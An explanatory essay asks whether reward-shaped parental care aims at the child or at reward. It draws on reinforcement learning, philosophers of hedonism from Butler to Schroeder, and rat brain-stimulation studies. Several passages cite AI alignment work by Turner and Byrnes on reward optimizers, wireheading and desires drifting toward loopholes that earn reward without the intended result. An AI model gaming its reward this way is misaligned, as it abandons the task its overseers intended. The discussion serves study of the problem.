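# Care as a learned value that reward shapes but does not maximize

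## The claim that reward shapes a parent's care without becoming its goal

Parents learn to care for their children, at least in part, and reward signals in the brain drive some of that learning. Two accounts of parental love fit this fact. In the first, the parent has learned that a thriving child brings good feelings, and looks after the child to get them. In the second, reward has taught the parent to want the child to thrive, and the good feelings are a by-product. Philosophers argued about which account is right long before anyone had heard of reward signals, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since run experiments that bear on the question. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also study it because they train AI systems with reward and want to know what goals those systems acquire.

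The dispute is about ultimate desires, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* defines as desires for something as an end in itself rather than as a means to something else. In the pill test for such desires, someone offers a parent a drug that would make their child seem, to the parent, permanently happy, healthy and affectionate. The child would in fact suffer, and the parent would not remember taking the drug. A parent should accept if they ultimately want the good feelings, and refuse if they ultimately want the child to do well. Most parents would presumably refuse quickly, but this is a prediction about what they would say and not yet evidence about what motivates them.

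The closest data come from studies of the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Weijers found 84% of participants against plugging in, and that Hindriks and Douven, using a shorter text, found 71% against. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, 53% chose to take it. When De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected, only 13% chose reality. These figures show that answers can change a lot with the wording, but they don't predict how parents would answer, because none of the scenarios was about a suffering child and Hindriks and Douven's pill changed how people felt without deceiving them about the world.

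Some people who refused the experience machine said that they could not ignore a husband and son. Scholars of the thought experiment tend to count such replies as a failure to follow instructions, since Nozick was asking only about a person's own good, but these are the replies that matter for the pill test. A parent might also refuse the pill because agreeing would feel terrible for the minute it takes to swallow it, and that motive would concern the parent's own feelings.

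### Reward, value and planning in a family

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from reward. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* describes the basic loop, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number, the reward. In a video game, the programmers decide how many points a move earns, but nobody does this for a parent. The warmth of an embrace reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out for itself that the embrace was good. Juechems and Summerfield call this difficulty the reward paradox.

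The reward signal is a quantity inside the learner that drives learning. When a baby smiles at its father, the smile is an event outside him, the reward signal in his brain changes what he is likely to do next time, and he feels pleasure. People use the word "reward" for all three in everyday English, which causes a lot of confusion.

An innate drive is an inborn mechanism that produces the reward signal. For example, milk rewards a hungry newborn without any learning. People may also have innate drives that respond to how others are faring. If so, a parent gets empathic reward, which is reward from perceiving or believing that someone else is doing well. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a theory of sympathy as a reward, points out that this reward comes even when the friend is far away. Belief is enough, so a mother gets empathic reward when her grown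 daughter phones to say that a new job is going well, and presumably gets just as much if the daughter is lying.

Learning depends on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Parents who expect a terrible night but wake to find that the baby slept through get a large positive error. By the tenth such night they expect it, so there is hardly any error.

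Credit assignment determines which thoughts, cues or actions the error strengthens. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. For a parent at the cot, what gets strengthened could include the song, the rocking, the dim lamp and the thought that the baby looked overtired.

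Over many such episodes the parent learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, a thought or a plan. This lets the parent expect reward on seeing a drowsy baby with a full stomach, before anything further has happened. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as getting up when the baby cries at three in the morning.

In model-free learning, a parent chooses actions that have worked before. A half-asleep parent rocks the baby because rocking has worked in the past, without predicting what it will do this time. In model-based learning, the parent learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to predict and score the consequences of each action. If the radiator is on and the baby is wearing two layers, the parent predicts that opening the window should help. Real parents surely do some of each.

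Wireheading means obtaining the reward signal directly, without the things that normally produce it. A father would be wireheading if he sat pressing a button connected to his own brain while his baby cried next door. The pill is similar, since it plants false beliefs and the innate drives then respond to them. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, distinguishes a weak wish for more reward, other things equal, from a strong wish that excludes all others. Hedonism is the human trait closest to a wireheading drive, and Byrnes takes this to suggest that almost everyone has the weak wish and almost nobody has the strong one.

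### One update at the cot

The textbook rule for learning a value function is the temporal-difference update. It has two lines:

error = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the current situation)

new value = old value + learning rate × error

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. The learning rate sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

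Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent is holding a crying baby, a situation with a learned value of 2. The parent rocks the baby until it is sleepy. This new situation has a value of 5, because a peaceful hour usually follows, and seeing the baby's face relax produces a reward of 3. With γ at 0.9, the error is 3 + 4.5 − 2 = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of holding the crying baby rises from 2 to 2.55. If everything goes the same way the next night, the error is 4.95 and the value rises to about 3.05. The gains shrink each night as the value approaches 7.5, where the error is zero and the reward still arrives but no longer changes the value.

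Reward has increased the value the parent places on holding a crying baby. The rule places no value on reward itself unless reward is part of how the parent represents the situation.

That "unless" matters because the rule does not specify how a brain should describe a situation. Suppose the parent's description has two parts, "the baby is in my arms" and "the lamp is low". A simple version of the rule raises the value of both parts equally. Only further experience makes their values differ. When the lamp is low on an evening the baby spends at its grandmother's, no such reward follows, so the error is negative and the low lamp loses value.

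### The argument in five steps

Applied to parents, the argument that reward shapes care without becoming its goal goes like this.

1. Innate drives produce reward in the parent when the child does well, for instance when it eats, laughs or stops crying.
2. Learning makes whatever preceded the reward more attractive.
3. What preceded it was mostly the child's state, along with the parent's thoughts about that state. The parent was seldom thinking about reward.
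4. The parent then plans with the desires already formed. Today's value function scores every plan, including plans that would alter the parent's own mind.
5. The plan of taking the pill contains a suffering child. It scores badly, so the parent refuses.

Step 2 is the least controversial, but it may be incomplete. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans*, an essay that compares Pope and Turner's theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory resembles conditioning but does not address top-down influences on what people come to value. New parents already have firm ideas about what mothers and fathers owe their children, and those ideas presumably affect what a reward strengthens.

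The argument depends mostly on step 3, and Byrnes gives two reasons for it. The first is timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever slightly precedes the surprise, the reward signal itself comes too late to get much. The second, nicknamed "finders keepers", is that once one thought predicts a reward well, the prediction error disappears, so a later thought that predicts the same reward gets no credit. For example, a mother who has loved her son for years may read that certain neurons fire when he laughs, but reading this does not by itself make her want those neurons to fire.

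Step 3 can fail. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) grants that people who eat pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be strengthen that thought and come to care more about reward. The same applies to a parent who picks up the baby thinking "now I'll feel like a good mother". Byrnes also raises the possibility that brains favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas when assigning credit. Some of the parent's care would then attach to the baby's smile rather than to the welfare it signals, and the parent might put off a vaccination because the baby screams.

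Empathic reward raises a harder problem. If it follows belief, then "my child is well" and "I believe my child is well" always precede the reward together, and no ordinary evening separates them the way the grandmother's evening separated the baby from the lamp. Painful discoveries might separate them. A mother who finds out that her seemingly cheerful son has been miserable at school for a year learns that her belief was false, and the shock could teach her to want such beliefs to be true and not just to hold them. Such shocks may be too rare to teach this, or they may be unnecessary because her thoughts were about the boy all along and hardly ever about her own beliefs. The argument requires either that the shocks are enough or that they are unnecessary, and the learning rule does not determine whether either is true.

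Step 4 is better supported, at least for a parent who plans. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicts. The drug would rate highly on their reward function but rates poorly on their value function, and they choose based on the value function. The same reasoning applies to the pill. Suppose a parent's value function assigns −10 to "my child suffers" and +3 to "I feel content". The pill scores −7, so the parent refuses it, even though it would bring years of uninterrupted reward. If the weights were −3 and +10 instead, the pill would score +7 and the parent would take it.

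Both parents learned from reward and plan with the desires they already have. They differ only in what they learned to value, so the fact that people are reinforcement learners does not determine the result of the pill test. The second parent is partway to being what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward with the task unfinished over finishing the task without reward.

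Brian Tomasik similarly argued that a smart enough AI system may see that wireheading would serve its current goals badly, though he called this speculative. It is also unclear what kind of learner the argument requires. In a note added in 2023, Turner places the essay in the model-free setting, where training adjusts the policy directly. Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion for model-based agents, which are designed to plan. Step 4, as written above, requires a parent who can foresee what the pill would do, because a parent who acted only on habit would have no habit for an offer nobody had made before.

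### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that reward explains parental love may mean that reward caused the care, that the care is about the child, or that the care stays about the child as the parent learns and understands more. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

If researchers blocked the relevant reward signals in an animal and it never began to look after its young, that would be good evidence that reward helps produce care, but it would not show what the care is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about evolution: the desire for water may exist only because it helped to spread genes, but it is still a desire for water. Evidence that care has sources other than reward also leaves its goal open. Children of 14 months spontaneously help someone they believe to be in need, which counts against the idea that all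 concern for others comes from reward and punishment but does not show what the child is after.

The claim that care is about the child concerns what would satisfy the parent's desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them, he never hears of it and his experience does not change, but his desire is not satisfied. The object of such a desire is the child. Refusing the pill would be some evidence that a parent has this kind of desire, subject to the doubts above about wording and motive, but it would not show whether reward or something else produced the desire.

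If a parent's care fades when its rewards stop, that shows the care depended on continuing reward, but not what the parent cared about. The philosopher Michael Slote, in a 1964 paper described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saw some support for egoism in theories on which a learned concern for others dies out once the basic rewards behind it stop. On those theories, the concern was only ever a means to the rewards. The temporal-difference rule suggests otherwise. Suppose holding the baby has its full value of 7.5, and both the reward and the value of the next situation fall to zero. The error is −7.5, so the value drops to 6.75 on the first night and keeps falling. It would fall in the same way for a parent who had wanted only the baby's comfort.

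Care that is about the child today may not remain so. Byrnes remarks that the older parts of the brain can edit a person's deepest desires, and that gradually losing love for one's children would be very different from a change of taste in ice cream. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes two opposite risks for designers of AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. If reward keeps reshaping an agent's desires, they may drift towards loopholes that earn reward without the intended result. If the reshaping stops early, the desires may carry over badly when the agent's understanding of the world changes. Parents can face both problems. A parent can discover that sweets make a child smile sooner than dinner does, and a parent whose care took shape around holding an infant must later extend it to a sixteen-year-old who needs to be left alone.

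A button that triggers reward in a father's brain would test more directly whether his care persists. If he refuses to press it, his refusal comes from a value function that the button has not yet changed. As Byrnes notes, reward updates the value function after a plan has been carried out, so a father who sincerely refused on Monday but pressed the button by accident on Tuesday might well want to press it on Wednesday.

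## Philosophers on whether care aims at pleasure, 1726 to 2016

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonists can agree that parents want their children to do well, but they think parents want this only for the pleasure they expect from it or the pain they expect to avoid. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, attacked the theory in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726, and philosophers still disagree about how much his arguments weakened it.

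### Butler's argument and what is left of it

Butler argued that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Many pleasures depend in this way on already wanting something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner who comes second in a race. She is happy if she hoped to finish in the top three, and unhappy if she cared only about winning. Butler concluded that the desire comes before the pleasure, and that it is a desire for the thing itself.

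The argument fits parents well. A father feels a rush of joy when his daughter first rides a bicycle on her own, while a stranger nearby sees it and goes back to reading the newspaper. This seems to be because the father wanted her to manage it and the stranger didn't care.

David Hume took up the argument in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that people pursue fame, power or revenge without regard to their interest, and that enjoyment follows "as the consequence of our indulged affections". He also described a mother who loses her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. Hume thought that anyone who attributed her devotion to self-interest had to explain what interest of her own she could have had in view, and that nobody had yet given a good explanation.

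A hedonist can reply that the mother was trying to escape the pain of losing her child and failed. Her testimony would not settle the matter, because people often can't report their motives reliably.

Sober (1992) found a gap in Butler's reasoning. Butler's premises are about what people want, and hedonism is a theory about why they want it. Butler pictures the father's case like this:

desire that she manages it → she manages it → pleasure

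The hedonist can accept all of that and put one more desire at the front:

desire for pleasure → desire that she manages it → she manages it → pleasure

The father still wants his daughter to succeed, and he still enjoys her success only because he wanted it. But he now wants it as a means. Butler could insist that the father's desire for her success is ultimate, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

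Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, offered a version that might have closed the gap. As Tilley (2018) reconstructs it in *Butler's Stone*, Kames argued that a kind deed pleases people only if they want to do it. They can't expect the pleasure until they have the desire, so the desire can't come from expecting the pleasure. Tilley objects that people can expect a pleasure before they have the desire it will depend on. For example, a couple with no particular wish for a baby may hear from all their friends that nothing has made those friends happier than having one. The couple then have some evidence that a child would please them, and may start wanting one for that reason.

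Other philosophers defend Butler by reading him as attacking a different theory, that every desire is literally a desire for pleasure. On that theory, someone who asks for a new watch really wants the pleasure of owning one. Tilley thinks Butler can't refute this theory either without begging the question, because a hedonist who holds it won't grant that anyone desires a watch, or food, rather than the pleasure it brings.

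According to Tilley, Butler's argument succeeds only as a reply to a common argument for hedonism, which holds that because people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want, they wanted it for the pleasure. If Butler is right that satisfying a desire often produces the pleasure, people will feel it whether the desire was ultimate or only a means. A parent's joy in a thriving child would then be no evidence for or against a selfish motive.

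### How a means can become an end

Sober's extra desire may have helped form a motive that no longer includes it. John Stuart Mill described how this happens in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and often want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that people could come to want virtue in the same way. They first value it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and through this association they come to want it for itself.

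Mill needed this account because he was trying to prove that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and misers and saints look like exceptions. He answered that once people want money or virtue for its own sake, it has become part of their happiness. This could mean that the miser now wants the coins themselves, in which case Mill has described how people learn to want something other than pleasure. It could also mean that the miser wants the pleasure of having the coins, in which case only the source of the pleasure has changed.

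Mill leaned towards the hedonistic view when he wrote that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because having it is a pleasure or lacking it is a pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* therefore counts him as an egoist, someone who thinks all ultimate desires are self-interested. Yet in the same chapter Mill also described people of settled virtue who carry out their purposes from habit, with no thought of pleasure, and persist when the pleasure has largely gone. A father who first got up at night to stop his baby's noise, and years later sits up with a silent, feverish teenager, could fit either description.

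The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a grown tree is no longer fed by its seed. One of his examples is a mother who did not want her baby and at first looks after it for fear of the neighbours and the law. She comes to love the child through looking after it. Years later she stands by her son even though he disgraces her and costs her money, and all her original reasons for caring for him are gone.

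The portrait is convincing, but it is weak evidence that her love sustains itself. Other rewards, such as the son's company on a good day, may have replaced the original ones. Testing whether a motive is autonomous in Allport's sense would require removing all of its rewards, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

### Slote's argument from reinforcement

Behaviourist psychologists explained behaviour by reinforcement, the strengthening of an action by its rewarding results. When they took rewards away from animals, learned behaviour often died out. Slote's qualified support for egoism in 1964 rested on theories of this kind. His argument follows, with a little detail added from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account.

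1. People are born with a limited number of primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, and all of them are basically selfish.
2. Every other motive, including concern for others, develops out of the primary drives through reinforcement.
3. These learned motives never become autonomous. If the primary rewards stop completely, the motives die out.
4. A motive that depends on primary rewards in this way is only a means to them.
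5. Therefore all ultimate desires are selfish.

Slote claimed only that the psychology of the day gave some reason to think the theory might be true, and he appears to reject egoism in later work.

The argument depends on a learning theory in which bodily rewards are the only basic ones, reinforcement is the only source of new motives, and no learned motive lasts after the bodily rewards behind it stop. Parents are a difficult case for this theory because a newborn gives them no food or drink and reduces their sleep.

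An innate drive that produces a reward signal when a baby laughs would be a counterexample to premise 1. An egoist might call this drive selfish because the signal occurs in the parent's own brain, but every reward signal occurs in the brain of whoever gets it. By that standard, all drives are selfish by definition, and the premise would be true whatever people cared about. Premise 2 is also less plausible now that learning theorists accept mechanisms well beyond conditioning, and the 14-month-olds who help unprompted are further evidence against it.

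Premise 3 is stronger. If human motivation worked only by the temporal-difference rule, a parent's care could not stay autonomous forever.

Premise 4 does not follow from any of this. William James noted that coal is a cause of a steamship's voyage but not the purpose of the voyage. Care might likewise need a supply of reward without being a way of getting it.

### What a desire is for and what keeps it going

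LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, accepted the dependence on reward but rejected egoism. He imagines a woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy. She naturally enjoys his pleasure afterwards, but her enjoyment is a consequence of the meal, not her motive for cooking it. Another woman might cook the same meal for her own satisfaction. LaFollette thinks their behaviour would eventually differ. The first would have cooked even if she had known that this time it would bring her no direct satisfaction, while the second would gladly skip the cooking if she could get the satisfaction some other way.

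Both women are doing what they want, and egoists sometimes blur the difference by saying so. But egoism becomes trivial if doing what you want is enough to make you selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade would then be exactly as selfish as one who pushes somebody else onto it.

According to LaFollette, egoism is right that people keep up an activity only if it has the effect of satisfying what they take to be their self-interest. His example is a woman who likes meat but becomes convinced that eating it is wrong. At first she keeps to vegetables out of duty. If the new diet becomes satisfying, as habits usually do, she will stick to it. Otherwise she will give up and either feel guilty or persuade herself that the arguments were always bad. A stepfather who starts out acting from duty might be in a similar position.

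LaFollette gives no experimental evidence that this holds for everyone, and the mother in Hume's example, who keeps nursing her sick child even as it destroys her, is a problem for his claim. He might answer that family members' interests merge, as he thinks they commonly do. But then almost any devotion would satisfy the parent's self-interest, and the claim would rule out very little.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, developed LaFollette's remark into a distinction between two theories. In inferential hedonism, a person wants something other than pleasure only because they believe that getting it will bring them pleasure. In reinforcement hedonism, people can ultimately desire all sorts of things, but each desire persists only because it is associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes. Inferential hedonism is about what desires are for, while reinforcement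 hedonism is about the mechanism that maintains them. Reinforcement hedonism could therefore be true of a mother who ultimately wants her son to flourish.

In Garson's account, pleasure can sustain a desire that is never satisfied. He imagines a monk who wants sex all his life, never has it, and keeps the desire because he enjoys thinking about it. A parent separated from their children could keep wanting to see them because imagining the reunion is pleasant. Garson also counts relief from pain as a kind of pleasure. This flexibility helps the account explain the mother in Hume's example, who may have taken comfort in imagining her child's recovery, but it makes a clear counterexample hard to find.

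### Garson's case against inferential hedonism

Garson has to show that inferential hedonism is false before reinforcement hedonism becomes attractive, and for this he relies on an evolutionary argument by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports that Sober and Wilson thought social psychology had failed to settle the question, because someone can always explain a helpful act by inventing an internal reward for it. They asked instead how natural selection would have led parents to look after their children.

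Evolution could have given parents an ultimate desire for pleasure and made childcare pleasant, so that they would look after a child because they believed they would enjoy it. Or it could have made them want the child to do well. Sober and Wilson argue that evolution could have produced either design about as easily, since both use ordinary beliefs and desires, and that neither burns more calories than the other. But the hedonistic design is less reliable, because a parent who stops believing that childcare is pleasant, for example after several nights with a colicky baby, loses the reason to continue.

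The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it, in which case the hedonist would be just as good a parent. Garson answers that this design still has an extra part that can fail to develop, and that small differences in reliability matter over evolutionary time. He calls the argument strong but defeasible. That seems slightly generous, because natural selection does not always produce the best design and nobody has measured how reliable either kind of parent would be.

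### Dickinson's rats and four objections

Garson draws on the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson for reinforcement hedonism. In Dickinson's theory, an animal has two sets of psychological processes. One consists of goals and beliefs about how to reach them, and the other of reflexes, habits and conditioned associations. The reflexes and associations usually track the body's needs, while goals can drift away from those needs. Pleasure and pain correct the drift by changing how much the animal values each goal.

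One of Dickinson's experiments shows the correction. A rat drank sugar water, and hours later Dickinson made it sick. The rat now had an association that would make it feel ill as soon as it drank sugar water again, but its goals had not changed, and it went after the sugar water as eagerly as before. When it tasted some, it felt sick at once and quickly lost the goal of drinking it.

Garson argues that the nausea stopped the rat from wanting sugar water, even though its desire had been about the sugar water and not about nausea. The philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out to Garson that inferential hedonists can explain this too, because the rat could have learned that sugar water no longer brings pleasure, and Garson concedes this. Dickinson's work favours reinforcement hedonism only for someone who has already rejected the inferential kind, so Garson's case depends heavily on the evolutionary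 argument.

Garson then replies to four objections.

- **Reinforcement hedonism would also make parents unreliable.** If care needs pleasure to keep it going, it looks fragile, and Sober and Wilson's argument seems to count against it. Garson answers that their argument compared designs with the same machinery and different desires. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ in the machinery itself, and nobody knows what each kind would cost an animal to run.
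- **It isn't really hedonism.** Garson thinks the name fits, because a desire would disappear if its link to pleasure broke. That is one way for pleasure and pain to govern people, as Jeremy Bentham said they do.
- **It is trivial.** "Pleasure" might turn out to mean whatever it is that reinforces desires. Garson points to the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's hypothesis that drugs can make addicts want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. A desire that lasts without any pleasure is therefore at least conceivable, so the theory could be false.
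- **Pleasure may not be the only thing that maintains desires.** Garson considers this probably the strongest objection, and admits that he has no argument against other mechanisms.

That admission leaves little support for the word "only" in reinforcement hedonism. Garson also accepts that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, might cause both pleasure and learning without the pleasure causing the learning, and that this would undermine his theory. His distinction would still hold, because even if the reward signal strengthens a desire and pleasure merely accompanies it, we can still ask what the strengthened desire is for.

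### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder had already separated reward from pleasure in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Carolyn Morillo, one of his opponents, had argued in 1990 that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre, and that people ultimately desire the events inside it. Schroeder replied that Berridge's experiments on rats had shown that wanting and liking can occur separately. He explains pleasure as the sense that one's desires are being satisfied more than expected, so pleasure depends on desire, much as Butler thought. The essay *Pleasure and Desire* instead explains desire through pleasure.

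Schroeder also rejects the most widely held theory of desire, that wanting something is simply being disposed to get it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora's desire for tea is a disposition to get herself some. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

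In the version Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. Pober (2024) explains this in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* using Schroeder and Arpaly's example of Juan, a novice dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If seeing the smile sets off a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as her approval. The reward here is the smile or the approval, not the signal. The desire is a lasting feature of how his brain is organised, so he still has it when he is asleep.

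Suppose that whenever a mother learns that her son is well, the news contributes to a reward signal in her brain. Slote thought this connection with reward might show that her concern was selfish, but in Schroeder's theory it makes her concern a desire, and the desire is for her son to be well. The pill would give her false good news, so the reward signal would arrive while her desire went unsatisfied.

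All of this holds only if credit assignment has connected the signal to the thought "my son is well" and not to something else, such as his smile. Researchers can use Schroeder's theory to decide where in the brain to look for the content of a parent's care, but not to predict what that content is.

The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related worry about Schroeder's theory, in which a hungry child reaching for a bread roll wants it only as a means to keeping blood sugar and other bodily quantities near their set levels. The reviewer doubts that this is all the child wants for its own sake. If hunger can be explained this way, parental love might be too, and a mother would want her son to thrive as a means to keeping some hormone steady.

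Pober argues that Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong part of the reward system. They tie desire to the reward received, not the reward expected, which are the two quantities behind the reward prediction error. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Her brain was presumably ready to treat frog legs as a reward before she took a bite, so the theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. The same would go for a man who dreads fatherhood but adores the baby on sight. Pober ties desire to expected reward instead, which fits both cases better. This also makes a desire much more like an entry in a learned value function, so experience can build it up or wear it away.

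### Care that would fade without reward

Suppose a fault in a mother's brain stops her son's welfare from producing any reward signal. She knows he is well, but over the following weeks she loses interest in him. Did she ever care about him, or only about the reward?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz proposed in 2019. They consider how a desire came about as well as what it is for. Learning from reward is ancient and found even in sea slugs, and they argue that it evolved only because it helped the animals that had it. They classify a desire for someone else's good that comes from such learning as altruistic, but in a "non-classical" way, because its source is partly egoistic.

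By this standard, even a wholly innate love of one's children could have a "selfish" source, because a parent who helps a child usually increases their own evolutionary fitness. The charge of selfishness would then apply to parental love in general and would not single out love that reward has shaped.

The mother's care would fade without the reward, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that she looks after her son in order to get the reward. Certain kinds of brain damage would also make her care fade, and nobody concludes from this that she really cares about having an undamaged brain. The way her care fades could help show whether she does it for the reward.

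Suppose she is told this evening, and believes, that from tomorrow her son's welfare will bring her no good feelings at all. If she wanted only the good feelings, she loses that reason to care at once, just as people stop going to a shop for bread when they hear it has run out. If she wants her son to be well and reward merely maintains the desire, the warning by itself changes nothing, and her care declines only as the missing rewards take effect. In the invented numbers used earlier for the parent at the cot, a value of 7.5 falls by a tenth each night, so it is still about 3.6 after a week and drops below 1 only after the twentieth night. The rat in Dickinson's experiment behaved in this second way, since it kept seeking the sugar water until it had tasted it again.

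Her actions on the evening of the warning would reveal even more. If she wants her son to be well, she has a reason to ring his grandmother and arrange for someone to look after him when his mother no longer cares. She would also turn down a drug that replaced the lost pleasure but did nothing for him. If she wanted only the pleasure, she should take the drug and would have no reason to make the call.

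Care that would fade without reward can still be care for the other person, as long as the desire that reward maintains is for that person's good. This holds only at a given time, since reward can keep changing a parent's desires.

Even the phone call would not convince everyone. Stich's hedonist believes that a thriving child brings pleasure, whatever the evidence, and so would ignore the warning and might call the grandmother too. Defenders of hedonism can always add a belief of this kind, though each addition makes the theory less plausible. Nobody can run the experiment on real mothers, but C. Daniel Batson and other social psychologists have run milder versions, in which they offer people an easier way to relieve their own discomfort and see whether they still help.

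## Experiments on reward in parental behaviour, since 1954

Neuroscientists can run experiments on rodents that psychologists could not run on human parents. They can reward a rat's brain directly, without involving a pup, make a mother choose between a place she associates with her pups and one she associates with cocaine, and silence dopamine neurons while a mouse learns to care for young. The results are good evidence that reward helps produce care, but weaker evidence about what the animal wants, partly because a mouse cannot be asked whether it would take the pill.

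### Rats with a lever to their own brains

James Olds, a young psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, put an electrode into a rat's brain to study an area that controls sleep, but the electrode missed that area. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back there. By the next day he could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a small shock. He then left the rat without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. It ran halfway down the right arm, where it got the shock, and never went on to the food.

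In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains with an electric current by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals that contained at least one press. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed much more while the lever worked. At some other sites, rats did everything they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference. Olds and Milner thought that the reward from septal stimulation might control behaviour more strongly than any other reward previously used in animal experiments.

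Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that one rat pressed a lever to stimulate its brain more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever, and endured more pain for it than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. The position of the electrode mattered a lot. A rat with its electrode further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for a whole day, as if it had had enough.

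These rats are the closest animal equivalent of the father with a button wired to his brain. Steven Byrnes expected that a father who pressed the button once by accident might want to press it again, and the rats did much the same. After the first shock, a rat sniffed around the box and handled whatever it found until it stepped on the pedal a second time. In a maze, rats took over 100 seconds to reach the pedal on the first run of day one and about 12 seconds on the first run of day four. They had not yet received any stimulation on day four, so they must have learned to expect it.

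The pedal experiment is relevant to the claim that care remains directed at the child, because it shows how quickly direct reward can create a new goal. But there were no pups in the box to compete with that goal. The rats also could not know what the pedal did before they first stepped on it, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a parent who understood such a pedal would refuse to press it.

### Wanting, liking and learning

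Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, so the rats were not necessarily in ecstasy. He judges liking by an animal's face. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't go and get food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine are keener to reach sugar but show no more sign of enjoying it. Dopamine therefore seems to have more to do with pursuing a reward than with enjoying it.

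"Wanting" in Berridge's sense is a pull towards something, often set off by a cue, and differs from an ultimate desire. A former smoker can feel a strong pull at the smell of a cigarette and still want never to smoke again. Similarly, a parent could "want" a drug while wanting, in the ordinary sense, to stay sober for the children. A surge of dopamine at the sight of a baby also doesn't measure pleasure, so it can't show that the parent is looking after the baby for pleasure.

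Dopamine can also teach an animal something without becoming much of a goal. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats' ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. Six rats got 20 pulses a second, close to how these neurons fire during a natural prediction error, and five got 50 a second, faster than the neurons normally fire. All the rats could press one lever for sugar pellets and another for stimulation.

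Rats given 50 pulses of stimulation and rats given 20 both pressed for it when a single press was enough. The experimenters then raised the requirement to an average of five presses and later ten. The rats on 50 pulses worked about as hard for stimulation as for food. The rats on 20 pulses kept working for food but not for stimulation.

The slower stimulation could still produce learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts a pellet, it usually learns nothing about a sound played along with the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and it is the laboratory form of what Byrnes nicknamed "finders keepers". In another experiment, with nine rats, Millard and colleagues stimulated the dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second just as the pellet arrived. This time the rats learned about the sound and spent more time at the food port when it played. They lost interest in the sound after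 the experimenters made them ill with that kind of pellet, so they had learned to expect that particular food.

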